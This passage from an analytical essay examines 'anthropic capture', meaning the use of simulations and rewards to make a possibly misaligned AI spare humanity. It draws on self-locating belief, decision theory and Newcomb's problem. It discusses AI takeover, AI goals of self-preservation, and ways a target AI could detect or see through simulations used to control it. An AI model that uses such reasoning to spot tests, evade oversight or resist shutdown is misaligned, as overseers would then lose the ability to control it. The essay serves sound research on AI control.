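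Supporters of SIA, including the physicist Ken Olum, can point out that it cancels the Doomsday argument. That argument starts from how early we come in the sequence of all humans. Being this early is more likely if there will be few humans in total, so under SSA we should expect humanity to end sooner than we otherwise would. SIA favours a large total by exactly as much as the Doomsday argument favours a small one. Bostrom grants that this may be the best thing about SIA, but he thinks there are other ways to resist the Doomsday argument.

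The main drawback of SSA is that its results depend on which reference class you choose. If the class includes all intelligent observers, the results can be very strange. In another of Bostrom's examples, Adam and Eve are the first two humans, and they know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them not to worry about pregnancy. It argues that if Eve conceives, they will have been the first two of billions of people, which is very improbable, whereas if she doesn't, they will have been the only two. Under SSA, if the odds of pregnancy start out even, the serpent is right that the chance is less than one in a billion.

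Ordinary cases have the same problem. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a game that lasts one or two rounds, depending on a fair coin flip. A player who knows she is in the first round gives a second round a probability of only 1/3 if her reference class includes herself in both rounds.

The calculation with q and N avoided these results by putting only the targets in the class. But a class can also be too narrow. In a large enough universe, any given set of experiences will occur in some brain, perhaps one that formed by chance from a black hole's radiation. If you compare yourself only with observers whose experiences match yours exactly, every theory of such a universe predicts your experiences equally well, so you can't use observations to choose between them. Bostrom rejects the narrowest class and prefers a theory in which the right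 class can vary with the reasoner's situation.

None of this shows which rule a powerful AI would follow, so even a simulator that knew q and N exactly would have to guess whether its target's credence was closer to 1% or 91%.

### Could the target detect a simulation?

The example so far assumes that the copies and the original have the same experiences. If some copies notice that they are simulated, a target that has looked for signs and found none has evidence that it is the original. If 99% of the 1,000 copies would find decisive evidence that they are simulated before they had to choose, only ten would find nothing, like the original. Under SIA, the credence in being simulated of a target that found nothing would then be about 9%, down from 91%.

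Kovarik and colleagues consider two doubts about whether a simulation could be indistinguishable from reality. The first is that this might be impossible in principle, for example because a conscious being could always tell that its consciousness was real. They find this hard to believe of an AI, which receives information about its surroundings as a stream of bits. A simulator could in principle supply the same bits, and the computer would run the AI in essentially the same way inside a simulation. Developers also already test many simple programs that can't distinguish a test from real use.

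The other doubt, which Kovarik and colleagues take more seriously, is that simulating the target might be impossible in practice. They imagine that Alice and Bob each want to give money to a charity, but only if the other does too. Each gives a program to Cecile, whom they both trust, and she runs the programs several times but donates according to only one of the runs. The programs receive only lists of numbers, so they can't tell which run is real. But if the programs had access to Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, Cecile would have to build perfect replicas of the banks' systems to hide which run was real. Kovarik and colleagues think it plausible that the difficulty rises sharply with how much contact an AI has with the world. A superintelligence about to take over the Earth would have a great deal of such contact.

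A simulator can save computation by leaving out whatever nobody is looking at. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, compare this to a computer game, which draws only the walls the player can see. They define a simulation as a world that produces the same observations with less computation than the observer expects. An inhabitant who has never seen a more detailed world may not notice anything missing.

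Fooling simulated copies of an AI is less helpful to a simulator that wants to influence the original in base reality. The original can examine its surroundings as closely as it likes, and the simulator has to show the copies the same detail. If the original finds more detail than it thinks any simulator could supply, it can conclude that it isn't simulated, even if every copy is fooled. The simulator has an advantage if the AI must choose early, before it has built any large instruments.

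People have proposed physical tests. Beane and colleagues suggested looking at cosmic rays for signs that space is a grid, as it might be in a simulation. Turchin and colleagues report another test, which used the errors that cosmic rays cause in computer memory. If these errors came from radiation hitting a simulator's hardware, a computer's location in our world would not affect how many it had. But when experimenters put a computer in a shielded underground bunker, it had far fewer errors. This is evidence that the errors come from radiation in our own world. It rules out this kind of leak from a simulator's hardware, but not a simulation that includes cosmic rays.

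Testing could also be dangerous for a copy. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (2018), Greene considers the risk that such an experiment would lead the simulators to shut the simulation down. According to Turchin and colleagues, he reasons that most experiments would find nothing, and that a successful one would make the simulation useless to anyone who wanted a faithful reconstruction of history. A target that took this risk seriously might decide not to test, and so remain unsure whether it is simulated.

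Even if a copy noticed something wrong, the simulator could delete the memory or rerun the scene without the mistake. It could also alter the copy's reasoning so that the copy never drew the right conclusion. So the original can't reassure itself by remembering that its tests found nothing, because an edited copy would remember the same thing.

This method has limits. The simulator has to hide the signs without changing how the copy makes its decision, or the copy will no longer show what the original would do. The possibility of tampering also gives the target a reason to distrust all its reasoning, including the reasoning that led it to suspect it is simulated. If it can't tell which of its thoughts to trust, it has no particular reason to obey a simulator.

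Another difficulty is that a simulated target may know nothing about the world outside. Bostrom supports his simulation argument with evidence about how powerful computers could become. Birch objects that if we are simulated, the simulators may have misled us about the laws of physics, so the evidence may not show what computers outside can do. White (2015), in *Simulation, self-extinction, and philosophy in the service of human civilization*, replies that we have more evidence of scientists who build realistic simulations for useful purposes than of evil geniuses who want to deceive us.

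White's reply makes it reasonable to think the outside world might resemble ours, but it only weakly supports a precise value of N. Birch's objection is stronger against Bostrom's anonymous simulators than against Nelson's promise, because Nelson's simulators would live in a future of the AI's own world, with the same physics. The AI could therefore estimate what their computers could do. Kovarik and colleagues draw a similar contrast. An AI that knows people are running copies of it can be unsure only about its own place in the world. If we learned that we were simulated, we would have to change our whole view of the world, and we still wouldn't know who was simulating us or why.

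The size of the universe might also be evidence against a simulation. A simulator with limited computing power can run many small worlds or a few large ones. The forum post *On Falsifying the Simulation Hypothesis (or Embracing its Predictions)* assumes that a simulation that takes n times as much computation is at least n times as rare. Suppose a simulator could run 1,000 copies in a small world, but the world the target sees would take 1,000 times as much computation. The simulator could then run only one copy in that world, and the target's credence under SIA would fall from 91% to 1%.

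This argument depends on how much of the apparent universe the simulator has to compute. Distant galaxies may take very little computation if they are only points of light in a telescope, but much more if the target can send probes to them. The supposition about rarity is also more plausible for simulators who don't care what they simulate. A simulator that wants to influence one AI in a large universe has to show its copies of that AI a large universe, even if the computation required means it can run fewer copies.

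### Do simulated minds count?

All these calculations count simulated minds among the observers that the target could be. This requires substrate-independence, the view that a mind doesn't have to run on a biological brain. Bostrom assumes this in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, though he notes that it is somewhat controversial. If simulated people have no experiences, then anyone certain of having experiences can conclude that they aren't simulated. Turchin and colleagues add that even if conscious simulations are possible, they might take more resources to run, in which case most simulated people might be unconscious. They also mention the opposing view that consciousness is a side effect of computation.

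The objection that a simulated copy might not be conscious is much stronger for a human target than for an AI. A human's copy might run on silicon while the human has a brain, but an AI and its copy both run on computers. If the copy has no experiences, the original probably has none either, so the AI can't use consciousness to tell which one it is.

Bostrom's discussion of reference classes suggests that SSA and SIA can apply to an AI without experiences, even though such an AI might not seem to be an observer. In a variant of Incubator, the machine creates a rock instead of the second man if the coin lands heads, and Bostrom says that the rock doesn't count. His reasons include that a rock can't bet or be wrong, and that nobody could be unsure whether they were the rock. An unconscious copy of an AI can bet and be wrong, and the original can be unsure whether it is that copy, so by these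 standards the copy seems to belong in the reference class.

When Thomas says that we are probably simulated, he means that this is likely given what we know. It could be likely in this sense even if conscious simulations were impossible, as long as we didn't know that they were. A target that is only fairly sure that simulated minds don't count should therefore lower its credence that it is simulated, but not to zero. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that they count, and would be 91% confident that it is simulated if they did, its overall credence should be about 18%.

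Another objection is that simulated minds should count for less than biological ones. Turchin and colleagues imagine splitting a computer into two thinner computers, each running the same mind on half the energy. It would be odd if this doubled the chance of being that mind. They suggest giving each mind a weight, or "measure", in proportion to the energy its computations use. A simulation that used less energy than a brain would then count for less.

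Turchin and colleagues answer their own objection by arguing that large numbers can make up for small weights. If each simulation uses a millionth of the energy of a brain, but there are a billion simulations for each brain, the simulations together have a thousand times the weight of the brains. A simulator could also use more energy per copy to give its copies more weight. If the original is an AI running on similar hardware, its copies may have as much weight as it does. Some theories base the weights on the length of the program needed to pick out a mind, rather than on energy.

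In *Are You a Sim?*, Weatherson raises a different objection to counting. He argues that someone with specific information about whether they belong to a group should rely on that information, not on how many people belong to the group. For instance, a doctor who knows your test results shouldn't judge whether you have a disease by how common it is among all her patients. This is a good reply to an argument that starts from the number of simulated people in the universe, since most of them would have lives quite unlike yours. It is weaker against a simulator that copies one target exactly, because the copy thinks it has all the specific information that the original thinks it has. The original could resist the argument only if its evidence were better than the copy's, as Weatherson suggested about Dr. Evil.

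## What the target must value for the influence to work

Even a target that is sure it is simulated has no reason to obey unless its simulator controls something the target wants. How much the simulator must offer depends on the target's goals and on what the target would lose by obeying if it were in base reality.

### The compliance condition

Let p be the target's credence that it is simulated, however it arrived at that figure. Let R be how much a copy gains by complying, compared with refusing, and let c be how much the original loses by complying. Both are amounts of whatever the target values. A target that maximizes expected value complies when

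pR > (1 − p)c,

which is true when p is above c / (R + c).

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, applies this kind of reasoning to an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, a standard example of an arbitrary goal. Suppose the AI gives up one planet by sparing humanity if it is in base reality, and gains ten planets if it is a copy. It then expects to benefit from sparing humanity if its credence that it is a copy is above 1 / (10 + 1), or about 9%. At a credence of 20%, the expected gain is 2 planets and the expected loss is 0.8. The 8% threshold for Nelson's rogue AI comes from the same formula, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 0.09.

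R has to be an average over all the simulators the target might have. If simulators would give the ten planets in only one in five of the simulations the target could be in, and would give nothing in the rest whatever the target did, R falls to two planets and the threshold rises to a third.

The AI may also lose more than one planet by sparing Earth. An AI in a hurry might want to turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes, and building the factory somewhere else would take longer. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Matolcsi allows for alien civilizations that might be expanding towards us and estimates the loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in a hundred million. That is far more than ten planets, but a reward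 of one part in ten million would be ten times the loss, which brings the threshold back to 9%.

The table shows how the threshold changes for an AI that values every planet equally. The number of planets within reach, a hundred billion billion, is illustrative.

| Cost to the original | Reward to a copy | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 planet | 10 planets | 9% |
| One hundred-millionth of the reachable universe | 10 planets | almost 100% |
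| One hundred-millionth of the reachable universe | One ten-millionth | 9% |
| Half the reachable universe | 10 planets | almost 100% |
| Half the reachable universe | Half | 50% |
| Half the reachable universe | All of it | 33% |
| Half the reachable universe | Five times all of it | 9% |

If the target must give up half the universe for a reward of ten planets, the threshold falls short of certainty by about two parts in ten billion billion. No target is likely to be that sure it is simulated. To bring the threshold back down to 9%, the simulator would have to give each well-behaved copy five times the resources the original could ever reach.

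### Goals that grow with resources

The AI in the table has a linear goal, so twice the resources are worth twice as much to it. A simulator can offer or withhold matter and energy. If the AI's credence that it is simulated depends on how many copies there are, the simulator can make up for a small reward by running more copies. Matolcsi points out that a million simulations giving ten planets each should influence an ideal expected-value maximizer exactly as much as one simulation giving ten million. The simulator hands over the same total in both cases, which limits how much influence it can have.

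Soares, in the comments on Matolcsi's post, concludes that the simulations themselves wouldn't influence an AI that cares about the universe beyond its own senses. He thinks only what humanity offers in exchange could influence such an AI, and he doubts that surviving branches of humanity would have enough to offer. Matolcsi grants that the number of simulations wouldn't matter to an ideal maximizer, but he would still run many because he isn't convinced that the first AI to take over will be one.

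Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, is more pessimistic about linear goals. He looks for weaknesses in decision-making that could make even a superintelligent AI fail in predictable ways. Developers might use some of these weaknesses to keep control of it. One candidate is a belief that it may be in a simulation whose controllers will turn it off if it misbehaves, which would work like an off-switch the AI can't disable. But an AI with an "insatiable" goal, such as a utility that is linear in the number of paperclips, may ignore this possibility even if it thinks it is probably simulated. It could achieve so much more in base reality that even a small chance of being there outweighs everything else.

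Suppose such an AI is 99.9% confident that it is a copy. Its simulators want it to give up its plans for the universe and serve humans, and in return they will let it keep resources worth a thousand planets. Complying gains it an expected 999 planets. But complying also carries a 0.1% chance of giving up a hundred billion billion planets, an expected loss of a hundred million billion, so the AI will refuse.

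Matolcsi reaches the opposite conclusion about the same kind of AI because his simulators ask for much less. The compliance condition depends on how much the AI gives up, not on how much it could achieve in total, so an AI that gives up one planet out of a hundred billion billion has a loss of only one planet to weigh. Casper's argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that capture could keep a paperclip maximizer obedient, but it doesn't rule out winning a small concession from one.

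His argument also assumes that there is less to gain inside a simulation than outside. Matolcsi disputes this when he discusses what people should do if they are probably simulated. He has heard the argument that they should act as if they are in base reality, because there they could settle the whole universe, while in a simulation they would probably keep only the server they run on and perhaps a few planets. He calls this the exact inverse of Pascal's Wager, the argument that you should act as though God exists because so much is at stake if he does. Here God almost certainly exists, but the stakes are higher if he doesn't. Matolcsi replies that the simulators' universe may be vastly bigger than ours, or even infinite, so a tiny slice of it could be worth more than everything we can see.

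The same reply applies to an AI. Suppose the simulators' universe has ten billion times as many reachable planets as the one the AI sees, and they would give a well-behaved copy a billionth of those planets. That is ten times as many as the AI could reach in the universe it sees. Even if the simulators ask for half of that visible universe, complying gains the AI more planets in expectation if it puts the probability that it is simulated above about 5%.

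This makes large demands possible in principle, but the target would have to guess the size of any universe outside its own, because it has no direct evidence about it. If its most likely simulators are humans in another possible future of its own world, as in Nelson's scheme, they have about the same resources as it does. Matolcsi suggests that they could run some simulations in which the reachable universe is much smaller than their own, to make AIs suspect that the world outside is bigger. But an AI in base reality could mistake itself for one of those simulated AIs only if its own universe also looked that small. This method would therefore let civilizations in large universes influence AIs in small ones, but would have little effect on an AI in a universe as large as the simulators' own.

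A larger outside world can even weaken the simulator's offer. Vassar suggested in a comment on *Things that could go wrong* that an AI might value an outcome by the fraction of the possible payoff it achieves, so small shares of the available resources would matter little to it. If the simulators' universe is the same size as the visible one, the planet example doesn't change, because the sacrifice and the reward shrink by the same factor. If their universe is a thousand times larger, ten of its planets are worth only as much as a hundredth of a planet in the universe the AI sees. The threshold for giving up one planet then rises from 9% to 99%.

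### Goals that modest resources satisfy

Bostrom limited his claim about capture to resource-satiable goals because they make the compliance condition easier to meet. If a few planets are enough to satisfy the target almost completely, a simulator can offer a reward nearly as good as total success, and the original loses little by giving up a large share of its resources. Casper, who credits the point to Bostrom, gives the example of a utility that keeps rising with the number of paperclips but approaches an upper limit.

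One such utility function is x / (x + 1), where x is the number of planets' worth of paperclips. Ten planets score about 0.91 out of a possible 1. A hundred billion billion planets score almost exactly 1, and so does half that number. If simulators ask this AI for half the universe and offer ten planets in return, it should comply even if it puts the chance that it is simulated at only about one in ninety billion billion. The AI with the linear goal would refuse the same offer unless it were nearly certain that it was simulated.

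An upper limit isn't enough if utility approaches it too slowly. Suppose utility is x / (x + k), where x is the number of planets and k is ten billion billion. This AI needs a large part of the universe to be moderately satisfied, and it won't give up half the universe for ten planets. It would still give up one planet for ten at a credence below 0.1%, because the first ten planets are worth more to a copy that has nothing than one planet is to an AI that has nearly everything.

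An AI with a modest-sounding goal can still want a whole planet's resources. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it does better by checking and rechecking the count than by stopping, so it can want the whole planet for checking equipment. This makes an uninfluenced AI more dangerous, but it shouldn't make capture much harder. If the AI is already 99.9999% sure it has made ten paperclips, all the resources in the universe can raise its probability of success by at most one in a million. If a simulator can decide whether a simulated copy of the AI succeeds or fails, the AI needs a credence of only about one in a million that it is such a copy for the influence to work.

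Satiable goals limit how much influence a simulator can gain by offering larger rewards. Once a reward is enough to satisfy the target fully, increasing it can't make up for the target's low credence that it is in a simulation. To gain more influence, the simulator then has to make the simulation more probable.

### Survival, reward signals and single tasks

Some satiable goals don't require any planets. An AI might care only about its own survival, or about keeping its reward signal (the number that scored its behaviour during training) high. The simulator can keep a copy of such an AI running or delete it, and can set the copy's reward signal to any value. It doesn't need to let the copy out of the simulation, because the computer that runs the copy is in the simulator's world.

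Matolcsi thinks humans could ask for much more from an AI like this than from a paperclip maximizer. He suggests guaranteeing a copy's survival if the copy hands power to a successor that shares human values and protects the old AI. A copy that only leaves humans alone would have a 50% chance of survival, and one that harms them unnecessarily would have at most a 25% chance.

Suppose the original had a 99% chance of surviving if it attacked humanity, 98.9% if it left humans alone and 95% if it handed over power. Leaving humans alone is better than attacking once p is above about 0.4%, and handing over power becomes the best choice at about 7%. An AI that cares only about survival might therefore give up control of the universe at a credence too low for a paperclip maximizer to give up one planet for ten.

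These figures assume that the AI cares about the survival of the instance making the choice. If it only wants some instance of itself to survive somewhere, a copy may accept deletion as long as it expects the original to continue. They also assume that the AI wants to maximize its chance of surviving. An AI that valued every extra year of existence equally would want enough energy to run for as long as possible, and its goal would be closer to linear.

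Nelson's rogue AI needs computing time from a simulator. A reward outside the simulation adds nothing, since the copy's calculation already counts toward the AI's goal. The main limit is the size of the task. A simulator may need little computing power to supply four hundred decimal places of some number, but it can't credibly promise to finish a calculation that needs more computing power than it will ever have.

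### Goals that count only base reality

A paperclip maximizer may not count simulated paperclips as paperclips. It could then reason that if it is simulated, nothing it does will change the number of real paperclips, and if it isn't, humans are in its way. R is then zero, so the AI refuses no matter how likely it thinks it is to be simulated.

This is also a problem for the off-switch that Casper describes. He relies on the idea that an AI with almost any coherent set of goals has reason to preserve itself. But an AI with a goal like maximizing the number of real paperclips wants to keep running only so that it can further that goal. A simulated copy that can't affect the number of real paperclips loses nothing when its simulator turns it off.

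A reward outside the simulation answers this objection in most cases. Matolcsi's simulators reward the AI with real planets, and they could make the paperclips there themselves without releasing the copy. The threshold is then 9% again. Even the "outside any simulation" goal that Nelson feared protects an AI only from simulators who offer rewards only inside the simulation.

But the simulator's world might itself be a simulation. If the target gives this a 50% chance and cares only about what happens in base reality, ten planets from the simulator are worth only five to the target, and the threshold rises to about 17%.

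Rewards elsewhere are also useless if the AI cares about the particular world it sees. Matolcsi finds it plausible that an AI trained on human data would have strong preferences about what happens to people. If those preferences concern the humans around it, it may stop caring about them when it learns that they were actors or had no experiences. Other AIs may want things that no decent simulator would provide. Matolcsi would try to find an acceptable substitute. For example, an AI that loves fox-hunting could get extra planets if it agreed to hunt robot foxes. He accepts that some AIs might want nothing humans could agree to, and that such an AI might still destroy the Earth.

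### Goals with no upper limit

The compliance condition breaks down if the target thinks it could gain an infinite amount. Casper discusses the St. Petersburg game, in which a $2 prize doubles each time a fair coin lands heads, and the player collects it at the first tails. The player has a 1/2 chance of winning $2, a 1/4 chance of $4, a 1/8 chance of $8, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, although every game that ends pays a finite sum. An agent that values every dollar equally would give up any finite amount to play.

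Vassar's AI sees a tiny chance of an infinite gain in base reality, so its expected loss from complying is infinite if complying makes that gain even slightly less likely. In the same comment on *Things that could go wrong*, Vassar suggested that an AI might instead see such a chance in some less likely type of simulation, and behave as if it were in that simulation. If the target sees infinite payoffs both from complying and from refusing, the condition compares two infinite quantities and can't determine whether the target will comply.

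Large finite rewards cause a similar problem. Suppose a target with a linear goal thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that a simulator would give it a hundred billion billion planets for attacking humanity. That offer has an expected value of a hundred million planets, so the target would prefer it to a certain reward of ten planets for sparing humanity. The target's behaviour then depends on whichever simulator it can imagine offering the most.

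One commenter on Matolcsi's post objects that an AI open to his argument would be open to this kind of exploitation in general, and so would never take over the world. That doesn't seem to follow, since an AI can accept ten planets for one at a credence of 9% without giving any weight to one-in-a-trillion chances. But a linear maximizer that follows expected value consistently has no principled point at which to start ignoring small probabilities. An AI with a bounded utility is much less vulnerable. If complete success is worth 1 to it, an offer with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being real can never be worth more than a trillionth, whatever the simulator promises.

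## What causal, evidential and updateless decision theory advise

The compliance condition treats the target as one agent making one choice. But copies that reason exactly as the target does will almost certainly choose as it does, and theories of rational choice differ on how this should affect the target's decision. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the target considers only what its own act causes. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it also considers what the act indicates about the other copies. Under updateless decision theory, it chooses the policy that would have been best for all of them to follow.

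### Dr. Evil's choice in numbers

Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should surrender because his plans are not worth the risk of torture, but Elga assigns no values to the plans or the torture. Suppose refusing is worth +10 to the original Dr. Evil, whose plans then go ahead, and −100 to Dup, whom the Philosophy Defense Force (PDF) then tortures. Surrendering is worth 0 to either man.

If Dr. Evil accepts that he is equally likely to be either man, and cares only about what happens to himself from now on, refusing has an expected value of

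0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45.

He should surrender under both CDT and EDT. Under EDT, his refusal would also be evidence that the other man will refuse, but this makes no difference to someone who doesn't care about the other man. He should refuse only if his credence in being Dup is below 1/11, or about 9%.

Now suppose he chooses a policy the day before the letter arrives, knowing that any duplicate will follow the same policy. He is then certain who he is. If he chooses only for his own benefit, he should plan to refuse, because refusing is worth 10 to the man on the moon. If he chooses for the sum of both men's payoffs, refusing is worth 10 − 100 = −90, so he should plan to surrender.

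The table gives the value of refusing for each theory and each view of whose welfare counts.

| Whose welfare counts | CDT | EDT | Policy chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "me, now" | −45 | −45 | +10 |
| Only the original's | +5 | +10 | +10 |
| Both men's, added together | −45 | −90 | −90 |

A follower of CDT who cares only about the original values refusing at +5 because he thinks there is a 50% chance that he is the original and refusing gains him 10, and a 50% chance that he is Dup and refusing does nothing for the original.

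The theories give different advice only in the first row. In the other two, they disagree about how good or bad refusing is but agree on whether to refuse. The problem in the first row is that "me" changes meaning. The day before the letter, it meant the man on the moon. Once Dr. Evil has read the letter, it means whoever is reading, who may be Dup. The dispute is therefore partly about whose welfare counts, not just about how to choose.

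Elga's argument about belief doesn't settle this. Dr. Evil could grant that he is 50% likely to be Dup and still refuse to surrender, because he thinks he should carry out the plan that was best for the man he cared about yesterday. Dup would then refuse for the same reason, and the PDF would torture him. I-centred concern gives whoever is reading the letter a strong reason to abandon the plan, while loyalty to yesterday's plan gives him a reason to keep it. Neither theory of choice determines which kind of concern he ought to have.

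The same question arises for an AI that wants to survive. If it chose its policy in advance for the sake of the original instance alone, threatening its copies achieves nothing. A paperclip maximizer is easier to analyse because its goal doesn't refer to the maximizer, so it wants the same paperclips whichever copy it turns out to be.

Choosing a policy for the welfare of one particular man also affects the "brain race" that worried Elga. He pointed out that Dr. Evil could fill his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as himself and each facing torture if it ever surrendered. The PDF could respond with thousands of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. With the payoffs above, and torture worth −100 on either side, a Dr. Evil who cares about "me, now" should surrender only if the PDF has at least one more brain than he does. A Dr. Evil who follows a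 policy chosen for the original alone can ignore both sides' brains, unless surrendering or refusing affects the man on the moon.

### What it costs to buy a concession

In this example, the target has a linear goal. As before, there is a probability q that the world holds simulators and N copies of the target, but no original. Otherwise it holds one original and no simulations. Each copy that complies earns b planets outside the simulation, so the simulators give a total of B = N × b planets if every copy complies. An original that complies loses c planets.

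An updateless target compares policies. Complying gains B planets with probability q and loses c planets with probability 1 − q, so it complies when

qB > (1 − q)c.

A target that follows CDT and the self-indication assumption (SIA) starts from its credence that it is simulated, which is p = qN / (qN + 1 − q). Its own act can earn only its own reward, so it complies when pb > (1 − p)c. Multiplying both sides by qN + 1 − q gives

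qNb > (1 − q)c,

and since Nb is B, this is the condition that the updateless target uses.

The number of copies drops out because extra copies raise the target's credence that it is simulated but also divide the same budget into smaller rewards, and these effects cancel exactly. The table shows this for simulators who have a 1% chance of existing, have 200 planets to spend, and want the original to give up one planet.

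| Copies | Credence in being simulated | Reward per copy | Expected gain from complying | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 200 planets | 2 planets | 0.99 planets |
| 1,000 | 91% | 0.2 planets | 0.18 planets | 0.09 planets |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 0.0002 planets | 0.0002 planets | 0.0001 planets |

The gain is about twice the loss in every row. The simulators gain nothing by making the target 91% or 99.99% sure that it is simulated.

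Simulators therefore capture such a target through a trade. They give it planets in the worlds where they exist, and the original hands over planets in the worlds where they don't. For each planet the original hands over, the simulators must give more than (1 − q)/q planets. This comes to 1 planet if q is 50%, 9 if it is 10%, 99 if it is 1% and 999 if it is 0.1%. If the original exists whether or not anyone simulates it, as in Bostrom's version, it loses c planets for certain by complying, and the minimum at 1% rises from 99 to 100.

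The exchange rate also limits what simulators can ask for. If q is 1% and their universe is as large as the target's, they could offer all of it and still get only a ninety-ninth of the target's universe, or about 1%. This supports Matolcsi's view that a paperclip maximizer might give up one planet, because 99 planets is a trivial number to a civilization with a hundred billion billion. It also supports Casper's doubts about keeping such an AI obedient. To get half the target's universe, the simulators would need to offer more than 49 universes of the same size.

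This result depends on the target having a linear goal. If each copy wants only to survive, the simulators can satisfy it completely just by running it, and they can add copies without reducing each one's reward. More copies can then give the simulators more influence over a target that follows CDT and SIA.

### When the number of copies matters

With the self-sampling assumption (SSA), and only the targets in the reference class, the target's credence that it is simulated stays at q however many copies there are. A follower of CDT who reasons this way complies when

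qb > (1 − q)c.

The original's choice now depends on the reward per copy. At a q of 1%, every copy has to earn more than 99 planets for the original to give up one, so simulators running a thousand copies would have to offer more than 99,000 planets in total. They do best to run a single copy and offer it the whole reward.

A follower of EDT sees more at stake in its choice. If it complies, the other copies probably comply too, so complying in a world with simulators is a sign that all N rewards get paid, and the gain is B instead of b. With SSA, the condition is then qB > (1 − q)c, the same as for the updateless target. With SIA, it is

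qNB > (1 − q)c.

This target counts the copies twice, once in its credence and again in its expected gain. If there are a thousand copies, it will give up a planet for a total reward of about a tenth of a planet. That is a terrible trade by its own standards because, judged in advance, complying has a 1% chance of gaining a tenth of a planet and a 99% chance of losing a whole one.

The table gives the total payment needed for one planet, with q at 1%.

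| How the target reasons | One copy | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Updateless | 99 planets | 99 planets |
| CDT with SIA | 99 planets | 99 planets |
| EDT with SSA | 99 planets | 99 planets |
| CDT with SSA | 99 planets | 99,000 planets |
| EDT with SIA | 99 planets | 0.1 planets |

With one copy, the required reward is the same in all five cases. A simulator that doesn't know how its target reasons can therefore avoid the most wasteful mistake by running one copy with a large reward. It can't then exploit a target that counts copies twice, but a superintelligence seems unlikely to keep a habit that harms it so much.

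### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

In 2011, Stuart Armstrong proposed anthropic decision theory as a way to avoid choosing between SSA and SIA. An agent using it gives each possible world its ordinary probability, without adjusting for its own existence or estimating how likely it is to be one copy or another. It then works out which other agents' decisions are linked to its own, and acts as if it controlled all those decisions at once. Beyond that, it only has to settle how it values the results.

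For example, Bostrom's Incubator creates one man if a coin lands tails and two if it lands heads. Suppose that each man, without knowing how the coin landed, can buy a ticket for £x that pays £1 if it landed heads. The men reason identically, so either all of them buy or none do.

A man who wants the largest total for everyone created counts two winners on heads and one loser on tails. He values buying at 0.5 × 2(1 − x) − 0.5x, which is positive when x is below 2/3. A man who wants the highest average counts heads as a gain of 1 − x and tails as a loss of x, so he buys when x is below 1/2. A follower of CDT would have the same limits with a credence in heads of 2/3, as SIA recommends, or 1/2, as SSA recommends. But neither man has used SIA or SSA, and their limits differ only because they want different things, since they agree about the coin.

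The same thing happens with simulators. A target that adds up the planets all its copies earn gets the condition qB > (1 − q)c, while one that averages over its copies gets qb > (1 − q)c, the same condition as CDT with SSA. When Dr. Evil chooses for both men, refusing is worth −90 if he adds their welfare and −45 if he averages it.

If Armstrong is right, a simulator needs to find out what its target values, not whether the target follows SSA or SIA. This is easy for a paperclip maximizer. It prefers more paperclips regardless of how many copies of it earned them, so it should add up the paperclips across copies rather than average them.

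Armstrong replaces the question "How likely am I to be the copy?" with the question of what to do, which will dissatisfy anyone who thinks the first question has a correct answer. The change seems harmless for a simulator's purposes, because a simulator cares about what its target does. A more serious gap is in the idea of linked decisions. The decisions of exact copies given the same inputs are clearly linked. It is much less clear whether an AI's decision is linked to that of a rough model of it, or of a different AI that happens to reason in a similar way, and the theory's advice depends on the answer.

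### Taking one box because you may be the simulation

For over fifty years, philosophers have used Newcomb's problem to debate the link between a decision and a prediction of it. In the problem, a transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

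EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, because people who do so usually find the million. CDT is supposed to recommend taking both boxes, since nothing you do now can change what is in the opaque box and taking both always gets you $1,000 more.

But suppose that the predictor makes its prediction by simulating you. The forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* argues that a follower of CDT should then take one box, an idea that others had published as early as 2005. One of its comments sets out the order of events:

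1. The predictor scans you and runs a simulation of you facing two boxes.
2. The simulated you chooses.
3. The predictor fills the real boxes to match.
4. The real you chooses.

The choice in step 2 causes the real opaque box to be full or empty, without any backwards causation. You don't know whether you are at step 2 or step 4. If each is equally likely, taking only the opaque box instead of both has a 50% chance of gaining you $1,000,000 and a 50% chance of losing you $1,000, an average gain of $499,500.

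The post applies the same reasoning to a bet like the earlier coin toss, which offered £10,000 to people who would pay £100 on tails. If the predictor simulates you seeing tails whenever the coin lands heads, then when you see tails you may be in that simulation. If the probability of that is 50%, paying the £100 has an expected value of £4,950, so a follower of CDT pays, as an updateless agent would.

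Both cases have the structure of anthropic capture. The predictor is the simulator, and the person in base reality gives up a small sum because of what the choice would achieve if the copy were making it. But the reward goes to the original, so the post has to assume that a simulated agent would act for its real counterpart, and it concedes that the argument may fail here. In Newcomb's problem, someone who cares about the original takes one box, while someone who cares only about "me, now" has nothing to gain as a simulation and takes both. The PDF's threat against Dr. Evil requires the opposite concern, since it works on a man who cares about "me, now" and fails on one who cares only about the original.

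A simulator can choose between these arrangements. If it thinks its target is selfish, it can reward or punish the copy. If it thinks the target cares about the original, it needs some way to benefit the original. A predictor in the same room can do this easily, but a simulator in another possible future cannot do it at all.

### What Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) asks whether a follower of CDT with suitable beliefs about which copy it is can always act on the policy it would have chosen in advance. That policy is the one with the best expected result when you take into account everything that depends on it, including predictions.

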